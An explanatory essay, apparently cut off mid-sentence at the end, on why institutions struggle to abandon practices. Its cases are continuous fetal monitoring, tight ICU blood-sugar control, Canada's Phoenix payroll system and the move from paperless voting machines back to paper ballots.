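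It is also unclear how much harm the extra seizures did. The largest trial, in Dublin in 1985, followed almost 13,000 women. When researchers checked the children at age four, equal numbers in the two groups had cerebral palsy, according to Ostrem-Niemcewicz and colleagues.

Most of these trials took place before 1994, when doctors performed fewer cesareans and babies had less advanced care, and Cochrane rates only two of them as high quality. But the case for monitoring every woman was that it would reduce deaths and disabilities, and half a century of research has not clearly shown that it does.

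### The defenders' case

Defenders of monitoring reply that the trials were too small to settle whether it prevents deaths. About one baby in 300 died, so the 11 trials that counted deaths recorded only about 110 in total. Their result is consistent with anything from two-fifths fewer deaths with monitoring to a quarter more.

Some pooled analyses have also looked only at deaths from lack of oxygen, the kind that monitoring is meant to prevent. *A study of an intelligent system to support decision making*, the plan for a British trial, cites one that found 58 percent lower odds of such deaths with monitoring. The range around that estimate was 2 to 83 percent, so the benefit could be large or almost nothing. Deciding why a baby died also takes judgment, so this result is less reliable than a count of all deaths.

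According to ACOG, Chen and colleagues compared 1.7 million American births and found fewer early deaths among babies whose mothers had electronic monitoring. The study was large enough to detect rare events, but it was not randomized, and it compared electronic monitoring with no electronic monitoring rather than with a nurse listening on schedule. Some women in the comparison group may have arrived too late to be monitored. In the 1980 survey, hospitals monitored 37 percent of women whose labor lasted under four hours and 54 percent of those in labor for twelve hours or more.

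Doctors also give more weight to a baby's death than to an unwanted cesarean. An obstetrician interviewed for *When Evidence Fails to Change Practice* (De Vries, Kane Low and colleagues, 2025) said she could help a woman recover from an unwanted cesarean but not from watching her baby die. Many parents would agree, but cesareans carry risks of infection, blood clots and death for the mother, and those risks grow with each later cesarean. Parents weighing these risks would want better evidence that monitoring saves babies.

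Staffing is a more practical objection. Every woman in the Dublin trial had one-to-one care throughout labor, so the trial showed that listening works about as well as monitoring when each woman has her own nurse, which many wards can't provide. The trial did not test what happens when a hospital removes its monitors without hiring nurses.

### Why wards keep the monitor on

Patey, Curran and colleagues (2017), in *Intermittent auscultation versus continuous fetal monitoring*, interviewed 12 labor nurses in Ontario. All 12 believed good evidence supported listening to the fetal heart at intervals, and 11 felt confident doing it. Yet eight said time pressure pushed nurses toward the monitor, which one called a "babysitter." Listening for a minute every 15 minutes takes only four minutes an hour, but a nurse has to be in the room each time, and near the end of labor she may have to return every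 five minutes. With a central screen, she can follow several women from one desk. Once a hospital has set its staffing with this in mind, going back to listening probably means paying for more nurses.

Many rooms also have a monitor beside the bed, while the handheld devices go missing or break. Some nurses found it hard to take a woman off the monitor. One said that doing so at a change of shift could seem to undermine the colleague who had attached it. Many hospitals record a trace for about 20 minutes when a woman arrives. Ostrem-Niemcewicz and colleagues report that, in trials, this routine test made continuous monitoring 30 percent more likely without improving outcomes for babies.

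The law reinforces the habit. Five of the Ontario nurses worried that without a printout they couldn't show they had acted properly if something went wrong. Thacker argued in 1989 that such fears were largely mistaken, since the law allows a doctor to follow a respectable minority practice. But De Vries and colleagues found that when medical evidence conflicts with common practice, American courts usually side with common practice, and doctors who followed their professional association's guidelines often lost in court. Common practice can therefore become the legal standard for judging anyone who departs from it.

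The printout gives less protection than many doctors and nurses expect. An obstetrician described a study in which experts judged the same traces twice, six months apart. When the researchers changed the stated outcome to a bad one, experts who had approved of the care said the doctor should have acted differently.

Meanwhile, staff have been losing the skill of listening to the fetal heart at intervals. By the 1980s, newly certified obstetricians were already uncomfortable with it because they had hardly done it in training. *Facilitators and barriers to the practice of intermittent auscultation fetal monitoring*, based on observations of 11 maternity units in England and Wales in 2024, describes it as a complex skill that midwives need to keep practicing. The researchers often saw it pushed aside. The Ontario nurses' confidence does not contradict this, because they volunteered for the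 study and had a median of 19 years' experience.

The loss mattered when midwives at one hospital in the Pacific Northwest tried to bring listening back. They got better at identifying and recording which women were eligible, but nurses listened in only 36 percent of the cases where it was ordered, and they asked for more training, according to *Identifying Eligibility for Intermittent Auscultation Fetal Monitoring in Low-Risk Midwifery Patients*. At the large teaching hospital that De Vries's team observed, the policy supported listening, yet most eligible women went on the monitor. The staff who did listen were mainly nurse-midwives, whose service had been there for more than 40 years. A group like this can preserve listening as a fallback when the rest of the hospital has stopped using it.

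### What the guidelines allow

Professional bodies accept listening to the fetal heart at intervals but differ in how strongly they favor it. Canada's obstetric society prefers it for healthy women in labor. The American Academy of Nursing tells nurses not to start continuous monitoring automatically for women without risk factors. ACOG says only that listening "may be used" for low-risk women who are not receiving oxytocin, a drug that strengthens contractions. It also notes that listening requires enough nurses.

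The condition about oxytocin excludes many women. Curtin and Park found that the share of births in which doctors induced labor doubled to 18 percent between 1989 and 1997, and that by 1997 doctors induced or stimulated labor in a third of all births, often with oxytocin. The condition has some basis, because the Dublin researchers found that monitoring helped only in long labors and those with oxytocin. But the growing use of oxytocin made monitoring harder to give up.

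It is also unclear which women count as low risk. According to the British trial plan, about 60 percent of women in labor met the British criteria for continuous monitoring. In Canada, Patey and colleagues report, most of the women on monitors are at low risk. A nurse-midwife in De Vries's study worried that the definition of high risk kept expanding to include what used to be considered normal.

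Researchers have put much of their effort into reading traces better. The British trial tested software that helped staff interpret them. It included 47,062 women, more than all 13 trials in the Cochrane review combined, and the software did not improve outcomes for mothers or babies. A later review of artificial intelligence for the same task also found no improvement for newborns. ACOG recommends against relying mainly on computers to read traces.

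### Blood sugar in intensive care

Staffing, lawsuits and lost skills help explain why wards keep using fetal monitoring. Few of these obstacles to reversal applied to tight blood-sugar control in intensive care, so it is a useful comparison.

Very sick patients often have high blood sugar. In 2001, researchers in Leuven, Belgium, reported that surgical patients were less likely to die if staff used insulin to keep their blood sugar between 80 and 110 milligrams per deciliter, about the range for a healthy person before breakfast. According to NEJM Journal Watch, critical care organizations pushed hospitals to adopt the practice for medical patients too. The Leuven team could not repeat its result in medical patients in 2006. In 2009, the NICE-SUGAR trial of 6,104 patients in many hospitals compared tight control with a looser limit of 180. More patients died under tight control, and more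 had dangerously low blood sugar.

*Effect of Published Scientific Evidence on Glycemic Control in Adult Intensive Care* (Niven, Rubenfeld and colleagues, 2015) examined what American intensive care units did after each trial. It used records of 353,464 patients in 113 units from 2001 to 2012 and classified each patient by their most extreme blood-sugar reading on the first day.

| | Before the 2001 trial | After the 2001 trial | After the 2009 trial |
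|---|---|---|---|
| Tight control (80–110) | 17.2 percent of patients | Rose 1.7 percent a quarter | No change |
| Low blood sugar (under 70) | 3.0 percent | Rose 2.5 percent a quarter | Fell 22.4 percent at once, then no change |
| High blood sugar (180 or more) | 40.2 percent | Fell 0.6 percent a quarter | No change |

The quarterly changes are relative, so a rise of 1.7 percent on 17.2 percent is only about 0.3 percentage points. About 29 quarters passed between the two trials. If the rise continued at that rate throughout, the share of patients under tight control would have reached

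17.2 × 1.017²⁹ ≈ 28 percent

The records cover 15 quarters after NICE-SUGAR. If units had abandoned tight control as quickly as they adopted it, the share would have fallen back to about 22 percent by the end of 2012. Niven's team found no fall, so too little time probably doesn't fully explain the lack of change.

The immediate drop in the rate of low blood sugar suggests that some units did respond, perhaps by giving insulin more cautiously. But by the same rough arithmetic, the share of patients with low blood sugar would have risen from 3 percent to about 6 percent and then fallen only partway back, to just under 5 percent.

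2 Minute Medicine's *Tight glycemic control common in ICUs despite evidence based literature* points out that the study used blood sugar as a stand-in for insulin treatment and had no comparison group. A patient whose sugar was normal without insulin counted as tightly controlled, which is probably why the figure was already 17 percent before the first trial. Some units may also have begun to doubt tight control in 2006, which would make the change in 2009 harder to see. Adoption was slow too, and most patients did not reach the tight range on their first day. The study is good evidence that these units changed more after the favorable trial than after the unfavorable one, but it covers only one practice and can't establish how much faster adoption is than abandonment in general.

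The result is striking because stopping would have been easy. A nurse needed no new skill or equipment to aim for 180 instead of 110. Stopping would also have saved work. Each blood-sugar check took about seven minutes of nursing time at a San Francisco hospital, according to a blog from the Society of Hospital Medicine. At one check an hour, that is nearly three hours a day for each patient. Ordinary switching costs can't explain why units carried on.

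According to the same blog, tight control had become part of national quality programs, which bundled it with other recommended treatments. Staff follow a target in a written protocol by default until somebody rewrites the protocol. This may explain much of the delay, though the study did not test that.

Intensive care units will face this situation again. In his doctoral thesis, *The De-adoption of Low-value Clinical Practices in Adult Critical Care Medicine* (2015), Niven reviewed intensive-care findings that other researchers had tried to replicate. The later research reversed 35 of these findings (49 percent), including 21 about practices that had first seemed beneficial.

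### Methods that help people stop

Niven's thesis also surveyed 109 publications on giving up medical practices. The most common approach, publishing the new evidence and waiting for doctors to act on it, was also the least successful.

*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 140 randomized trials of more active methods. Just over half aimed to reduce antibiotic prescriptions, and most of the others targeted other drugs, scans or laboratory tests. One common method is audit and feedback, in which someone counts how often doctors use an unwanted treatment and shows them the results.

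| Method | Trials | Change in unwanted care | Certainty of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Educating clinicians | 11 | −10 percent (−21 to +2) | Low |
| Audit and feedback | 6 | −13 percent (−25 to 0) | Low |
| Educating clinicians, with audit and feedback | 20 | −23 percent (−32 to −13) | Moderate |
| Educating patients | 4 | −16 percent (−51 to +21) | Low |
| Educating clinicians and patients | 10 | −30 percent (−43 to −13) | Low |
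| All three together | 5 | −34 percent (−58 to 0) | Low |

If a clinic wrote 100 unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions a month, educating its doctors and showing them their own prescribing figures would cut that to about 77. That is worthwhile, but most of the unwanted care would continue. The trials followed doctors for a median of only 287 days, which is too short to show whether old habits return.

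These results apply better to blood-sugar control than to fetal monitoring. A doctor can stop prescribing an unnecessary antibiotic with the next patient, and an intensive care unit can change its blood-sugar target almost as easily. A labor ward that wants to listen to the fetal heartbeat instead of using electronic monitors needs enough trained nurses first, and feedback reports don't provide them.

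Educating patients might still help in labor wards. De Vries's team had found that more than a third of pregnancy websites and books did not mention listening, and that new mothers were surprised to learn that monitoring carried any risk. In a follow-up survey, more than 80 percent of the women thought staff should ask for consent before using monitoring.

Hospitals can also change the defaults in their electronic records, for instance by removing a test from a standard list of orders. *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care* found 50 studies of such methods in primary care, including alerts and altered order lists. The evidence that they work is still limited. Across four trials of computer prompts with clinician education that Raudasoja and colleagues pooled, unwanted care fell by 16 percent, with a range from a 55 percent fall to a 37 percent rise.

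## Canada's Phoenix pay system

Canada's federal government launched a new payroll system, Phoenix, in 2016. Phoenix underpaid some employees, overpaid others and left some unpaid. Within months the government had good reason to give it up, but had already dismantled what it would have needed to go back. More than ten years and C$5 billion later, the government still uses Phoenix. Intensive care units, by contrast, could easily have given up tight blood-sugar control, but for years most showed no sign of doing so.

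### Savings that depended on cutting advisers

In 2009 the Canadian government used a 40-year-old computer system to pay 290,000 people in 101 departments and agencies. About 2,000 pay advisers did much of the work by hand, entering promotions, overtime and leave and correcting mistakes. Officials thought the software was failing, and departments were struggling to keep their advisers, so the government started two projects with a combined budget of $310 million. The first moved the pay work of 46 departments to a new center in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The second replaced the old software everywhere with a customized commercial product, which became Phoenix.

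The government expected to save $70 million a year from 2016–17, mostly by employing fewer pay advisers. Between 2012 and early 2016, the 46 departments eliminated about 1,200 adviser positions, and the Miramichi pay centre hired 460 advisers and 90 support staff. According to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018), each adviser had previously handled an average of 184 employees' files. The plan assumed 400 under Phoenix. At that rate, 460 advisers could cover exactly the 184,000 employees of the 46 departments, with no spare capacity.

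By July 2015, the Miramichi advisers were each handling only about 150 files on the old software. Many experienced advisers had chosen not to move to New Brunswick, and their replacements were still learning the job. The plan required each adviser to become more than two and a half times as productive. Public Services and Procurement Canada, the department in charge, knew this but neither hired more advisers nor revised its forecast.

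### What managers knew before the launch

In spring 2012 IBM, the contractor, told the department that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build and launch. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that controls spending, had approved $155 million. The three executives responsible for the project cut the work to fit the budget instead of asking for the other $119 million. They removed or postponed more than 100 pay functions, including the processing of retroactive pay, and shortened the gap between the two launch waves from seven months to two.

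The executives in charge of Phoenix dropped most of the testing that might have stopped the launch. In June 2015 they cancelled a trial in one department because the software had major defects and there was no time to reschedule without delaying everything else. Public Services and Procurement Canada, which ran the project, never tested Phoenix as a whole system. When auditors checked 111 of the 984 functions planned for launch, 30 were missing. Of the other 81, a fifth had failed their tests and had not been retested.

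In January 2016, fourteen departments, including some of the largest, reported serious concerns. On February 11, Gartner, a consulting firm hired by the Treasury Board's staff, warned that Phoenix might not pay people accurately or on time. It recommended starting with a few departments whose pay was simple, and running the old and new systems in parallel.

Parallel running means that the old and new systems both calculate the same employees' pay for the same period. If the old system calculates $2,400 for a clerk and the new one calculates $2,250, she receives $2,400 while an adviser finds out why the figures differ. The government stops using the old system only after the two systems' results have matched for several pay periods. Until then, a fault in the new software takes up advisers' time but doesn't affect anyone's pay. The drawback is that staff have to enter every promotion and every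 hour of overtime twice.

Officials had already told senior civil servants that the government lacked the money and the advisers to keep the old system running if Phoenix was delayed. That was probably true, but only because the project had cut the advisers and counted on the savings. The executives did not consider Gartner's report before the launch. On February 18 they told their deputy minister, the department's top civil servant, that everything was ready, and left out the serious problems they knew about. The first 34 departments switched to Phoenix on February 24, and the other 67 followed on April 21.

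Nobody recorded a decision to launch Phoenix. The auditors concluded that the three executives had in effect decided to launch it, and called the project an "incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight." The executives controlled nearly all the information that reached the deputy minister, and most of the project's committees reported to them. The department's own internal audit group planned four audits of Phoenix but carried out none. The auditors who reviewed the project doubted that the executives fully understood its problems, so the executives may have misjudged how bad things were more than they covered it up.

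### How the backlog grew

A hypothetical case shows how the errors built up. A border officer fills in for her supervisor for three weeks and is owed extra pay. Her department sends in the paperwork afterwards, as it always has, but Phoenix works properly only if changes are entered as they happen. The executives had postponed the function for retroactive pay, so an adviser has to work out the amount by hand. The adviser can't use parts of Phoenix for about five of the ten working days in each pay cycle, because entering data while it calculates pay causes errors. The request joins a queue, and the officer may wait months for her money.

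About a quarter of all outstanding requests concerned this kind of temporary promotion, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Phoenix Pay Problems* (2017). The report gives these figures for the 46 departments that Miramichi served:

| Date | Employees with an outstanding request | Outstanding requests |
|---|---|---|
| January 2015, Miramichi fully staffed | 15,480 | 41,774 |
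| January 2016, just before Phoenix | 35,912 | 95,589 |
| April 2016, all departments on Phoenix | 72,182 | 206,223 |
| June 2017 | 152,517 | 494,534 |

The backlog had more than doubled in the year before the launch, while advisers were still using the old software. The loss of experienced advisers was therefore already causing damage, and Phoenix made it much worse. In April 2017 about half of federal employees had an error in their pay, up from 30 percent a year earlier. Two months later the government owed 51,000 people a total of $228 million, and 59,000 people owed it $295 million.

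The department took four months to recognize that the problems were serious, and for a time it blamed other departments' staff for entering information wrongly. Late paperwork did cause many errors. But departments had sent in paperwork late for years, and Phoenix was not ready to replace the old system because it couldn't cope with late paperwork as the old system had.

### Why the government could not go back

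Returning to the old arrangement would have required experienced staff and up-to-date records as well as the old software. The people who knew how to run the old system had retired, moved to other jobs or stayed behind when the work went to Miramichi. The employees' records were now in Phoenix, and every two weeks there were more hires, raises and leave to re-enter in the old system. The unprocessed requests and any errors Phoenix had introduced would have carried over too.

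The department finished its contingency plan less than two weeks before Phoenix launched and never tested it. In all but one of the plan's scenarios, Phoenix would keep running while staff fixed the problems. The VA, by contrast, still had VistA running at most of its hospitals when it paused the rollout of its new records system.

Canada's government promised savings that depended on dismantling the old pay arrangement, and it made the cuts before the new system had been shown to work. The resulting shortage of advisers then became an argument for launching on time. An institution can lose its fallback this way without anyone deciding to rule out a return, because each cut looks like progress on a plan that managers have already approved.

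The government did reverse much of the staffing change. By mid-2017 it had added or planned to add nearly 1,400 people to deal with pay problems, more than the 1,200 positions it had cut. It opened pay offices across the country and gave some departments their own advisers again. But these people were using Phoenix, and many were new to the job.

### What Phoenix cost

If the plan had worked, the $310 million project would have paid for itself in about four and a half years. But in 2017 the government expected to spend $540 million on repairs over three years. Senior official Alex Benay said in CFJC Today's *Top public servants unanimously opposed ‘big bang’ pay switchover for public service* (2025) that the total had passed $5 billion by June 2025. That is about 71 years of the promised savings.

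The extra cost has continued. The Government of Canada's *Phoenix pay system expenditures, 2024–25 ($ millions)* lists $146.1 million for additional pay work attributable to Phoenix, such as extra advisers. This is more than twice what Phoenix was supposed to save each year by reducing the number of advisers. According to *Don’t hide the cost of Phoenix*, a statement by the public service union PSAC, the Treasury Board has recommended that the government stop publishing what Phoenix costs, which may make such comparisons harder.

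An earlier case in Australia suggests that organizing the repairs sooner would not have made them cheap. Queensland Health, a state health department, launched a faulty payroll system for 78,000 employees in 2010. It had a full repair plan within four months, while Canada still had no comprehensive structure for managing its repairs after 16 months. Queensland nevertheless spent more than $1.2 billion over eight years, or about $15,000 per employee. Canada's $5 billion comes to between $14,000 and $17,000 per employee, depending on the year used to count the workforce. The comparison is rough because the two totals cover different periods and kinds of spending.

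### Which decision would have kept a way back

The least risky safeguard was the trial that the executives cancelled, which would have put only one department's payroll at risk. But they cancelled it because of defects they already knew about, so more evidence of defects might not have stopped them from launching the system.

Keeping seven months between the two waves would have helped more. If managers had again taken four months to see that the problems were serious, 67 departments would still have been on the old system. The warning signs might have been weaker and slower to appear with only a third of departments on Phoenix, but managers would have had another three months to notice them before the second wave.

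Running the old and new pay systems in parallel would have protected people's pay most directly, but by February 2016 too few advisers remained to do this on a large scale. The most important decision was therefore the earlier one to cut the advisers before Phoenix worked. If the government had kept them, it could have run both systems, stopped the rollout after the first wave, or returned to the old system.

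The promised savings give a rough idea of what that would have cost. Cutting a net 650 positions was the main source of the $70 million:

$70 million ÷ (1,200 − 550) ≈ $108,000 per position per year

1,200 positions × $108,000 ≈ $130 million per year

The estimated cost per position is probably too high, since some of the $70 million was to come from other efficiencies. But the calculation leaves out the cost of maintaining the old software. It also leaves out the 55 departments that had kept their own advisers, about 800 people, who would have had to enter everything twice. If the double entry had required another 800 people, the total would have been about $215 million a year. Two years would have cost $430 million, less than the government's first estimate for repairs and under a tenth of what it has spent since.

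Keeping the advisers would not have fixed Phoenix. The auditors examined two of the departments that had kept theirs, and both had great difficulty getting accurate information into the system on time. Some advisers would have left anyway once they knew their jobs were ending, so the government might have had to pay them to stay. The old software would eventually have needed replacing, but it was still paying people. An agency that kept an alternative could use it, as Statistics Canada did when it paid its temporary workers for the 2016 census through its existing system.

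### The replacement

The government is now replacing Phoenix with Dayforce, another commercial product, so its payroll will remain automated. It confirmed the choice only in May 2025, nine years after Phoenix launched.

The pay rules are one reason for the delay. Phoenix had to apply more than 80,000 rules from more than 105 collective agreements, as well as other contracts. A review after the launch concluded that the government should have simplified the rules first, but changing them requires the unions' agreement. By September 2025 the government had made the unions a proposal on only one of the four areas it had identified for simplification in 2022, and had agreed no further changes with them, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Modernizing the Pay System* (2026). Dayforce is therefore building extensions to handle the old rules. Nine are planned, compared with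 hundreds of customizations in Phoenix, according to Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026), notes for a parliamentary hearing in May.

The backlog is another reason, because any errors left in it could carry over into Dayforce. In March 2026, 206,000 transactions were waiting, down from about 618,000 in January 2018. Of these, 92,000 were more than a year old, though the department had aimed to have none that old by then. The number of these older transactions has recently fallen by about 6,000 a month, and at that pace the department would clear them around the middle of 2027. In September 2025 the department counted 186,000 late transactions while the auditors counted more than 233,000, partly because the department doesn't count time spent waiting for other departments to send documents.

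This time the government is paying to run the old and new systems in parallel. Since November 2025 it has been calculating the same employees' pay in both and comparing the results, as the Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* (2025) describes. It will also move departments in groups and keep Phoenix running for those that haven't moved. Benay said the most senior officials had unanimously opposed switching about 350,000 people at once. The department's preliminary estimate for the cost of the new system is more than $4.2 billion, excluding what departments will spend on the change. A detailed estimate is due in December 2026.

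Running two systems is expensive, and in January 2026 the department cut three years from the schedule, partly to limit that cost. It now aims to move everyone by March 2031. The auditors warned that this could leave less time to test the system, clean up records and train staff, all of which the Phoenix executives had cut short. The department is still moving far more cautiously than in the Phoenix rollout, when the waves were two months apart. The supplier may also support Phoenix until at least 2036, so the department has some room for delay.

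As of late 2026, no department has switched to the new pay system. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission is due to go first, in 2027–28, followed by Shared Services Canada, which runs the government's computer networks, and Public Services and Procurement Canada, which is in charge of the new system.

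## Electronic voting machines and the return to paper

Between 2007 and 2017 the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany and the American state of Virginia all gave up paperless voting machines, and none of them had trouble like Canada's with its payroll system. A payroll system has to pay people every two weeks from records that keep changing, whereas a voting machine is used for a day and starts from zero at the next election. Dutch and German voters went back to paper ballots counted by hand. Ireland scrapped its machines before using them nationally. Virginia bought new equipment that works with paper ballots, so its reversal was partly a replacement.

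### Why nobody can recount a paperless vote

The Netherlands, Ireland and Germany bought machines from the Dutch company Nedap. The voter presses a button on a keypad laid out like a ballot paper and checks the choice on a small display. The software then writes the vote to a removable memory module, as Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) described. When the polls close, the machine adds up the stored votes and prints the totals.

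Suppose 600 people vote at one polling station, 320 for candidate A and 280 for candidate B, but a software fault records 30 of A's votes for B. The machine reports 290 for A and 310 for B. Comparing the total with the number of voters doesn't reveal the fault, because both are 600. If A demands a recount, the machine reads the same memory and prints 290 and 310 again. If there were paper ballots, officials could count them by hand and find 320 votes for A.

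A machine can avoid this problem by printing a slip that the voter checks and drops into a ballot box, or voters can mark a paper ballot that a scanner reads. Officials can then count the paper by hand if anyone doubts the electronic result. Jacobs and Pieters (2009) point out in *Electronic Voting in the Netherlands* that officials need a rule for which record counts if the two disagree.

### The Netherlands: 19 months

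The Dutch government began promoting voting machines in 1994. Local councils liked them because they gave fast results and allowed fewer polling stations. By 2006, 97.7 percent of municipalities used them, according to the Election Process Advisory Commission's *Voting with confidence* (2007). The Duitsland Instituut reported that the country had about 8,000 machines, which would have cost around €40 million at the commission's price of €5,000 each. Only one institute tested them, and it published neither its reports nor the software.

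In mid-2006 Rop Gonggrijp founded a campaign group called We Don't Trust Voting Computers. The group got hold of a few Nedap machines and worked out how the software ran. On October 4, seven weeks before a general election, it showed on national television that someone with access to a machine could swap its program chips and make it miscount. The campaigners also showed that a machine could play chess, to make the point that these were ordinary computers. The display also gave off radio signals that someone nearby could use to find out how a person had voted.

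The minister responsible had the chips replaced and the machines sealed. The intelligence agency then found that the radio problem was much worse in a touchscreen machine from another supplier, Sdu. Three weeks before the election, the minister suspended the Sdu machines. About 10 percent of voters, including those in Amsterdam, had been due to use them. Some districts borrowed spare Nedaps and others voted on paper.

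The ministry still defended the remaining machines, arguing that under proportional representation a small number of altered votes could not change much. But on September 27, 2007, the commission, which included Jacobs, found that the machines were not transparent or verifiable enough. Four days later, in a case the campaigners had brought, a district court decertified every Nedap machine. NDI's *Netherlands* (2013) reports that the company appealed without success.

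The commission wanted elections to keep using machines. Voters would choose on a screen, check a printed ballot and put it in a box, and a scanner would count the ballots. The commission estimated that the hardware would cost about €60.9 million, excluding custom software and shielding against radio leaks. Engineers then built a shielded prototype printer that weighed almost 100 kilograms. On May 16, 2008, the government decided that people would vote on paper, and parliament rejected the government's proposal to let poll workers count the paper votes by machine.

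The new equipment was hard to justify because it would rarely be used. Dutch elections are held about once a year, so over ten years the hardware would have cost about €6.1 million per election, or roughly €680 for each of the country's 9,000 polling stations. Paper ballots and boxes are cheap, though hand counting needs more staff, takes longer and produces errors. Some blind voters also lost the audio guidance that a few municipalities had added to their machines.

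### Ireland: €54 million and no national election

Ireland tried Nedap machines in three constituencies at its 2002 general election and then bought about 7,500 of them, hoping to avoid the long hand counts that its complicated voting system requires. After the public raised concerns, the government set up an expert commission, whose first report, in December 2004, led to more testing. In July 2006 the commission advised against using the machines without changes to their hardware and software. That year the prime minister, Bertie Ahern, warned that without electronic voting Ireland would be a laughing stock "with our stupid oul pencils," according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pencils, not pixels*.

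In April 2009 the government cancelled the project, largely to avoid the cost of fixing it. The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Termination of Major ICT Projects* put spending up to May 2009 at €54.4 million, including €41 million for the machines, or about €5,500 each. In 2006, storage was costing €696,000 a year, according to an answer in the Irish parliament (Oireachtas, 2006). Some local officials had signed long leases for the space, one running until 2029.

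In 2009 Phil Hogan, then an opposition politician, asked why the decision had taken so long. In 2012, as minister, he signed a contract to sell the machines for recycling. The Irish Times' *Controversial €55m e-voting machines to be scrapped* gives the price as €70,267, or about €9 a machine.

The department's accounts may have made the decision harder. They listed the machines as an asset with a 20-year life, so cancelling the project meant writing off most of that value, even though the money could not be recovered either way. The auditor judged that stopping was correct because it avoided further spending. The delay did little harm to voters, who used pencils throughout.

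### Germany: a ruling without a failed machine

German towns decided for themselves whether to buy voting machines. In the 2005 federal election, about two million people in five states voted on Nedap machines. They lived in 39 of the 299 constituencies, according to Karpen's *Zur Verfassungsmäßigkeit des Einsatzes von Wahlcomputern*. Two citizens challenged the election, and on March 3, 2009, the Constitutional Court ruled that using the machines had been unconstitutional.

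The court held that elections must be public, so any citizen must be able to check the essential steps of voting and counting without expert knowledge. Nedap's machines stored votes only electronically, so voters and officials had to trust the software. Defenders of the machines had pointed to seals, official testing and criminal penalties for fraud. The court replied that checks by officials could not replace checks by citizens, and that publishing the software's code would mostly help specialists. It also found that the need for a quick result did not justify an exception, because Germany usually had preliminary results within hours using paper ballots.

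A machine could pass every security test and still fail to meet this standard. The court found no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, and it let the 2005 result stand. It also left open the use of machines that produce a paper record the voter can check. *Voting machines* (2022), by the Federal Returning Officer, whose office runs federal elections, notes that the ruling does not ban the machines in principle, but federal voters have not used them since 2005.

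Germany held its next federal election on paper, nearly seven months after the ruling. This changed little for most of the country, because 260 constituencies had not used the machines in 2005. The towns that had bought machines bore the loss. Knapp (2009), in *Alles Bingo oder was?*, a talk at a hackers' conference in Cologne, described these towns as stuck with a lot of electronic scrap.

### Virginia: 59 days

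In Virginia the state certifies voting equipment, while counties and cities choose it and mostly pay for it. In 2014, 113 of the state's 133 localities used paperless machines that were more than ten years old. The state's elections commissioner told Congress that the governor had asked for $28 million to replace them and that the legislature had refused (Cortés, 2017, *Testimony of Edgardo Cortés*).

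After complaints about the 2014 election, the state examined one model, the WINVote, and found its wireless network switched on. An employee of the state's technology agency, who had no experience with voting equipment, manipulated a WINVote from an office down the hall. The state decertified the model 55 days before the June 2015 primary. About 30 localities had no budget for new machines, but vendors had enough stock and competed for the business by offering favorable financing.

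Virginia stopped using its remaining paperless machines in 2017. Hackers at the DEF CON conference in July had broken into several types of voting machine, and one attendee published the password for a system in use in Virginia. The state asked its technology agency whether it would vouch for the machines' results if anyone disputed them, and the agency would not do so without qualification. On September 8, 59 days before the election for governor by Cortés's count, the state board voted unanimously to decertify the machines. The Associated Press (2017) reported that one member had planned to vote against decertification because the election was so soon, but changed her mind after a closed briefing.

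Cortés said about 30 localities were affected, but the state's press release, reprinted in Election Academy's *Virginia Decertifies DRE Machines* (2017), gave the number as 22. The Washington Post reported that seven of those were already replacing their machines. All the affected localities had new equipment in time for early voting, which began about two weeks later, and Cortés said nobody reported equipment problems in November. He was describing his own department's work, but serious failures in a closely watched election would have been hard to hide.

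The last localities to switch were mostly poor and rural, because they had not been able to afford new machines. Decertification forced them to pay for replacements but came with no funding.

### What made the returns possible

| | Extent of use | Who ended it | Public failure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 97.7 percent of municipalities | Ministers, a court and parliament | Televised demonstration | 19 months from the broadcast |
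| Ireland | Three constituencies in the 2002 election | Cabinet | Critical expert reports | Over 4 years from the first report |
| Germany | 39 of 299 constituencies | Constitutional Court | None | Nearly 7 months from the ruling to a federal election on paper |
| Virginia | 113 of 133 localities in 2014, 22 to 30 by 2017 | State board | Hacking conference and state tests | 59 days for the last machines |

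All four places used the machines only at elections, so nobody depended on them in between. The machines held no records that staff would have to move to another system. The next election also set a deadline. Ireland, which had stopped using its machines after 2002, had no such deadline and took the longest to decide.

The Netherlands returned to paper voting even though nearly every municipality had switched to machines, so the return didn't depend on the plentiful experience with paper that Germany and Ireland still had. Marking a ballot and sorting ballots into piles are easy to learn, unlike listening to a baby's heartbeat during labor, and a fallback this simple can be revived after long disuse.

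Central authority made it easier to abandon voting machines in the Netherlands, Germany and Virginia, where localities owned the machines but needed permission from a higher level of government to use them. Withdrawing that permission ended the machines' use everywhere at once, and the people who withdrew it did not have to write off the purchase. The Irish government had paid for its own machines, which may be another reason for its delay.

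The failure of voting machines in public tests gave the Dutch and Virginian authorities a reason to act quickly. Virginia's legislature had tried to curb the machines, with little effect, before state technicians took control of one. Such tests are possible only if outsiders can get the equipment. Virginia had no power to demand machines for testing, and the vendor of one model, the Hart eSlate, refused to supply any. A public failure isn't essential if a court can decide that voters are entitled to check the count, as in Germany.

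### Why Brazil and India kept electronic voting

Brazil and India also use their machines only at elections, so they too could go back to paper. They have kept electronic voting largely because paper ballots had worked worse for them.

Brazil has voted electronically nationwide since 2000. On its old ballots, voters in legislative races had to write in a candidate's name or number, and many people with little schooling made mistakes. On the machine, a voter types a number and sees the candidate's photograph. In *Voting Technology, Political Responsiveness, and Infant Health* (2015), the economist Thomas Fujiwara compared towns just above and below the population cutoff that determined which ones used machines in 1998. The machines reduced the share of state legislature votes that were blank or invalid by more than 10 percentage points. In the Netherlands, only 0.3 to 0.4 percent of paper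 ballots were blank or invalid, so machines could do very little to reduce that share.

Brazil's machines still print no record that a voter can check, and in 2021 the lower house of its congress rejected an amendment to require one. The authorities invite outside experts to attack the machines before elections, and they run test votes on a sample of the machines on election day. These tests are evidence that the machines work, but they would not satisfy the German court, because voters must still trust the software.

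India adopted machines nationwide in 2004, partly to stop gangs from seizing polling stations and stuffing ballot boxes. Its machines accept only a few votes a minute, which slows that kind of fraud. They now also print a slip that the voter can see through a window before it drops into a sealed box. Officials compare the slips with the electronic count for five randomly chosen machines in each state assembly constituency. If someone had altered a tenth of the machines, the chance that all five were clean would be

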